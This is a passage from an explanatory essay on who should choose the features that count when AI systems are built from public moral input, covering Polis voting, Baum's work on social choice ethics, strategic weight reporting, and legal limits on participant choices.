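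The researchers removed statements they considered hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant or repetitive. After the vote, they merged similar statements and rewrote the successful ones as instructions for a model. These decisions can matter as much as the votes. Suppose one person writes that an AI should not give medical advice, and another writes that it should tell people to see a doctor. If the researchers merge the two, the constitution might permit advice that the first person wanted to forbid.

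The votes removed other statements. Polis uses people's voting patterns to sort them into opinion groups, and the researchers looked for statements with support across these groups. With two groups, the measure is roughly the share who agree in one group multiplied by the share who agree in the other. In an invented example, one group contains 70% of participants and the other contains 30%:

| Statement | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Everyone together | Polis measure |
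|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.81 |
| B | 99% | 60% | 87% | 0.59 |

The two statements are almost equally popular overall, but A does much better on the Polis measure. The measure makes it harder for a large group to impose a principle that many people in the small group reject, and for the small group to add a concern that the others don't share. A person can propose almost anything, but a proposal that passes the researchers' review still needs broad agreement.

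About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The new ideas included a principle that responses should be accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias on a standard test, and the two models performed about equally well on language and mathematics. These tests don't measure how closely the model follows what the participants wanted.

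Votes on statements, like other questions asked one at a time, don't show how people would make trade-offs. Almost everyone may agree that an AI should be honest and that it should be kind, without saying what it should do when an honest answer would hurt someone.

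## Who should decide which features count

Participants in the public constitution project could propose principles, but the researchers screened the proposals. Some people will object that this gave the researchers too much power, and others that experts should write such lists from the start. Data on people's preferences can't settle this, because the two sides disagree about whose preferences should shape the list.

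### Reasons to leave it to developers and experts

Developers have to obey the law whatever participants tell them. If residents vote that a US housing programme should favour applicants of one race, the vote doesn't make this legal or excuse the developers. Professional ethics can rule out more features. A transplant surgeon who believes that doctors should never judge their patients' worth will refuse to use a score that includes criminal record, however popular that feature is.

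Experts also know facts that most participants don't. Few people would guess that excluding online gamers from a job ad's audience would disproportionately exclude black users. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, there is no general method for identifying morally relevant features, and existing work typically handles the problem separately for each task. Someone therefore has to use judgment, and it seems reasonable to rely on people who know the subject.

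A common list makes studies easier to compare. Dong and colleagues had weights for the same features in every country in their experiment, so they could calculate how each country would decide the same 10,000 randomly generated dilemmas. If people in each country had named their own features, the researchers could have compared the lists but not the weights. However, any mistake in a common list affects every study that uses it. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* makes a similar point about elicitation methods, which researchers share across many domains. A team could get most of the benefit of a common list by using a shared core of features and adding those its own participants name.

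Open questions can also bring in prejudice. In 2017, Conitzer, Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong asked how to remove "bias, prejudice, and confusion" from people's judgments, in a passage that Conitzer (2023) quotes in lecture slides. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users who talked to it. A vocal minority taught it obscenities that many others didn't want.

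Tay is weak evidence for expert control, though. The people who talked to it most had the most influence, and Baum thinks that giving everyone an equal say might have produced better results. In the kidney interviews, almost all participants volunteered that race and gender should not count, without needing an expert to exclude race for them. They may, however, have been careful about what they said in front of an interviewer.

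### Reasons to leave it to participants

Many people believe that individuals should have a say in decisions that affect them. Baum calls this the procedural justification for building AI on society's values and compares it to the American slogan "no taxation without representation". People have less of a say if they can only weight features that someone else has chosen.

Websites that advise voters show how much the list of features can matter. They ask people about policy and recommend the candidates whose answers are most similar. According to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), the people who write the questions determine which political disagreements count. It cites research finding that seemingly small choices, including some about the questions, substantially changed the recommendations of the Swiss site Smartvote. If no question mentions animals, a voter who cares most about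 animal welfare still gets a recommendation, and may not realise that it leaves this concern out.

The procedural argument supports asking the people a system will affect, who aren't necessarily the people who take part in a study. Baum gives the example of self-driving cars that learn from their passengers. Passengers may want to travel fast, but everyone else has to live with the extra pollution. In one study he cites, a car's energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on its programming. If developers asked only passengers which features should count, emissions might be left out.

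Developers may also share blind spots, since they often have similar training and use the same datasets. In *I think this is fair* (2025), stakeholders chose the features they would use to check whether a loan system treats people fairly. They chose a much wider range than the AI experts in earlier work cited by the paper, who often chose only age, gender and whether the applicant was a foreign worker when using a well-known German credit dataset. Some of the stakeholders' features may not have been useful, but a team that checks only three features will miss unfairness that involves other features.

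A vote can also make the developers' choices look like the public's. *Participatory Moral AI Is Not Neutral* (August 2026) identifies three choices that developers make before anyone votes: which features to include (feature scoping), whom to ask (voter sampling) and how to word the questions (question framing).

Suppose a hospital surveys the public and then announces that the public has decided heavy drinkers should wait longer for a kidney. If the survey described patients only by age, drinking and cancer, participants decided how much drinking should count relative to the other two features, but the hospital decided that nothing else would count. Patients who object to the policy may be told that it was the public's choice, even if most of the public would also have considered whether a patient has dependents.

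*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) compares deliberate manipulation of aggregate values to sham elections, which authoritarian rulers use to create a "veneer of legitimacy". A developer can create the same impression unintentionally, because reports usually give more space to the number of voters than to the features they couldn't vote on.

### Decisions that come before any vote

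In his 2020 paper, Baum argues that developers can't avoid imposing some of their own ethical views, even if they build an AI to follow society's. They first have to make three kinds of decision:

- Standing is about whose views count.
- Measurement is about how to find out what those views are.
- Aggregation is about how to combine them.

Developers can't leave these decisions to the process, because the process can't begin until someone has made them. Even if society later votes to change the rules, someone has to decide who votes. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

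The choice of features fits best under measurement on Baum's list, although it isn't a separate item there. A study can record a view only if its questions let participants express it. Developers still have influence when participants name the features, because the answers depend on the method. Baum imagines an environmentalist who likes to drive fast. A car that learned from her driving would travel quickly, but one that learned from a questionnaire about how she should drive would save energy. A developer who interviewed her would probably include emissions among the features, while one who watched her drive would have little reason to. Baum thinks a case could be made that either method measures her true view.

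He concludes that developers can't use public opinion to avoid thinking about ethics. He accepts a weaker form of the procedural justification, that consulting society at most reduces how far developers impose their own views. He also argues that whose views count (standing), how those views are identified (measurement) and how they are combined (aggregation) can matter more than whether developers consult society at all.

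Although developers can't be neutral, some of their choices are more intrusive than others. They have to decide whom to ask, but they don't have to decide in advance that dependents are irrelevant. A team that asks 100 people an open question imposes less than a team that gives them three features. The difference may matter a great deal to a parent who needs a kidney, because people answering an open question can say that dependents should count.

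Baum also identifies a tension between two reasons for consulting the public. One is that people have a right to a say, which doesn't depend on their choosing well. The other is that crowds produce better results. This second reason requires a standard of "better", and it would be circular to take that standard from the crowd. Testing whether participants produce better feature lists than experts would require such a standard, and without one, a claim that either group's list is better has little meaning.

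In his 2024 paper, Baum adds that developers may be able to pick, from several defensible designs, the one most likely to give the result they want. For example, a team that wanted young patients to receive more kidneys could drop waiting time from its list "to keep the survey short". Nobody could tell from the survey alone whether this was the real reason. The team could guard against this suspicion by publishing its rule for keeping features before collecting any answers. The kidney exchange researchers used a sensible cutoff, the point where support fell sharply, but a team can find that point only after counting the answers.

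Baum thinks some influences on people's values are good, such as ethics teaching, and he counts the campaign for women's suffrage as a good change to the process. Developers therefore need a standard for telling good influence from bad. They can't derive it from society's combined values, because the influence they are judging may have changed those values. An interviewer who explains dialysis and one who calls heavy drinkers "irresponsible" will both affect which features people name. Most people would accept the first and object to the second, presumably because the explanation is true and relevant, while the insult pushes participants towards an answer.

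Baum notes that AI systems built on society's combined values are still uncommon and mainly used for research. His examples of manipulation come mostly from elections and political history, so they show what could go wrong but not how often developers engage in manipulation.

### Minorities can lose on a list they helped to write

Even if participants control the list of features, a minority can lose when developers combine everyone's weights. Suppose a kidney programme asks people what should count and uses the averaging method that Feffer and colleagues analysed. Seventy percent care only about years of life gained and 30% care only about time on the waiting list, so the programme includes both features, with average weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If both features are on the same scale, a patient who has waited longer but would gain fewer years gets the kidney only if their lead in waiting time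 is more than about 2.3 times the other patient's lead in years gained.

Strategic answers make this worse. By the formula in the paper, the majority could report weights of about 0.90 for years gained and −0.43 for waiting time, as if long waits should count against a patient. The average weight on waiting time would then be:

(0.7 × −0.43) + (0.3 × 1) ≈ 0

The minority's feature is still on the list, but it has no effect. The minority can't respond by reporting a larger number, because the method gives every set of weights the same overall length. When the two groups are similar in size and want nearly opposite things, the paper proves that no pair of reports is stable, so at least one group always has a reason to change its report.

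Feffer and colleagues argue informally that people wouldn't have to coordinate to do this, but they would need to know the direction of the average and the size of each group. Most people who take an online survey don't know these things, but a committee could learn them if it retrained its system every year and published the weights.

Other ways of combining weights have different drawbacks. If the programme used the median weight for each feature, nobody would gain by lying, but waiting time would get a weight of zero even if everyone was honest, because most people give it zero. The programme could instead use the weights of one person picked at random. Nobody would gain by lying then either, and the minority would have a 30% chance of getting its way, but critics cited by Feffer and colleagues say this leaves too much to chance. The programme might also pick someone who wants to count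 race, so it would need firm limits on the list of features. Conitzer quotes a proposal to use only the moral values that everyone shares, but in this example there are none.

A feature list protects a minority mainly by leaving out features that the majority could use against that minority. If race isn't on the list, the majority can't give it any weight, although they may be able to use a related feature instead. This protection therefore depends on who can remove features. If removal requires a majority vote, the people a feature would harm may lose that vote too.

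One of the voting rules that Dong and colleagues tested lets groups block policies, and a team could similarly let smaller groups block features. But heavy drinkers could then block drinking as a feature, and older patients could block years of life gained. So the team would have to judge the reasons for a block as well as count the people who wanted it.

### When the law forbids what participants ask for

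Suppose a US city asks residents what its public housing system should consider, and many say that applicants should belong to the neighbourhood's main ethnic group. The law forbids this. The developers can remove the feature, which amounts to a veto. They can also disclose what residents asked for and why they left it out, and they can explain their reasons to the residents and ask again.

How much justification a veto needs depends partly on why the developers asked for people's judgments. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for the people whose judgments shape language models. They may extend the designers' judgments, provide independent evidence about moral or other facts, or have authority of their own.

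The same distinction is useful for feature lists. If participants only help developers apply views the developers already hold, the developers can drop any answer freely. If the answers are evidence, the developers need a reason to think an answer is mistaken before dropping it. If participants have authority, the developers also have to show what limits that authority, even when they are sure the participants are wrong. They can cite a valid law as such a limit, but not their own discomfort.

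Ethnicity must be removed from the final system, but the developers still have to decide whether to show it in the questions. If they leave it out, residents may guess it. Suppose residents give a weight of 0.4 to membership of the main ethnic group and 0.5 to ten years' residence in the area, and they assume that long-term residents belong to the group and newcomers don't. The fitted weight on residence is then 0.9, and nearly half of it comes from ethnicity. The developers could instead state each family's ethnicity in the questions and delete its weight afterwards, which would leave residence at 0.5. But residents would then have to compare families by ethnicity, which could make such comparisons seem acceptable. Telling residents that both families have the same background would prevent both the guessing and the comparisons, provided that residents believe it.

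The developers may still need records of ethnicity to check the finished system for discrimination. A veto on using a feature to make decisions doesn't have to rule out using it for these checks.

Returning to the residents can help the developers understand the reasons for their answers, but the developers shouldn't suggest that the use of ethnicity is negotiable. Some residents may say they worry that long-standing neighbours will have to leave the area. The developers could then propose years of residence as a lawful alternative, but they would have to check its effects. If 60% of applicants from the main group and 20% of other applicants have lived there for ten years, the new feature would favour the main group's applicants three times as often. This ratio of 3 is far above the limit of 1.25 that Speicher and colleagues suggest for targeted advertising.

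The developers could let outsiders judge the veto by publishing every feature they removed, how many people had asked for it and why they removed it. This is especially useful when the rule is open to debate. For example, the German commission's guidance on self-driving cars conflicted with the public's wish to save the young. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) describes this conflict as strong motivation for eliciting people's preferences on public policy. The conflict is also a good reason to tell lawmakers what people want, but it doesn't entitle a car manufacturer to ignore a rule in the meantime.

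Developers can disclose only what they know they have removed, and they may not notice what is lost when a language model condenses a thousand answers into twenty features. Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, points out that no formal framework existed for checking whether such summaries faithfully represent the people consulted, and proposes a way to measure this. Until developers have a reliable check, they should keep the original answers and let independent reviewers compare them with the list of features.

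### When participants leave out something vital

Participants may also omit a feature that experts consider essential. In *I think this is fair*, 16 participants said that protected or sensitive features weren't relevant to whether someone would repay a loan. This is a good reason to keep gender out of the loan decision, but also to check whether the system treats men and women differently. An expert who adds gender to the list for that check isn't necessarily overruling these participants, because people who think gender shouldn't affect a loan should want to know when it does.

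Some features that participants omit don't need a vote. A hospital can require medical compatibility even if no participant in a kidney study names it. The developers can make compatibility a condition for every match and use the feature list only to choose among the possible matches.

Deciding what to do is harder when adding the experts' feature is partly a moral judgment. Suppose doctors want to avoid wasting organs by considering how likely a patient is to take the medication that protects a new kidney. Participants may think this punishes people with unstable housing or poor access to care.

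Experts should need less justification to add a feature than to remove one, because participants can ignore an added feature but can't weigh one that is missing. The difference is smaller in practice, because some people will start to use a feature when they see it in a table. Developers can reduce this problem by marking the feature as the experts' suggestion and letting participants reject it before they compare patients.

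Giving participants reasons and asking them again works better here than for a forbidden feature, because they can still change the outcome. The doctors could explain how often kidneys fail when patients miss their medication and ask whether this should count. People in the kidney interviews sometimes changed their minds about a feature while explaining their reasons, so a second discussion may produce a more considered answer, but it may also lead people to defer to the doctors. Developers could test for this deference by having some groups hear only from the doctors and others also hear from patients who had struggled to get their medication.

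A second discussion can still be too narrow. *Deliberating the Algorithmic Future* reports on citizen juries, in which members of the public deliberated about AI ethics. The juries helped to include people's own accounts and to make sense of the issues, but the process limited the problems people could raise and discouraged other ways of thinking about them. A team that asked only "Should likely medication use count, yes or no?" would risk imposing the same limits. Participants should also be able to say that the hospital ought to help patients get their medication instead of giving them a lower priority.

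If participants still reject the feature, the developers should find out whether the disagreement is about facts or values. Participants may doubt that missed medication damages kidneys, but they have no special authority on that question. They may instead accept the evidence and think that fairness to disadvantaged patients matters more. If the participants include the people who will depend on the system, and the law leaves the choice open, the doctors' expertise doesn't entitle them to overrule that judgment. The hospital could publish an estimate of how many more kidneys would fail without the feature, to inform participants and the people accountable for the programme.
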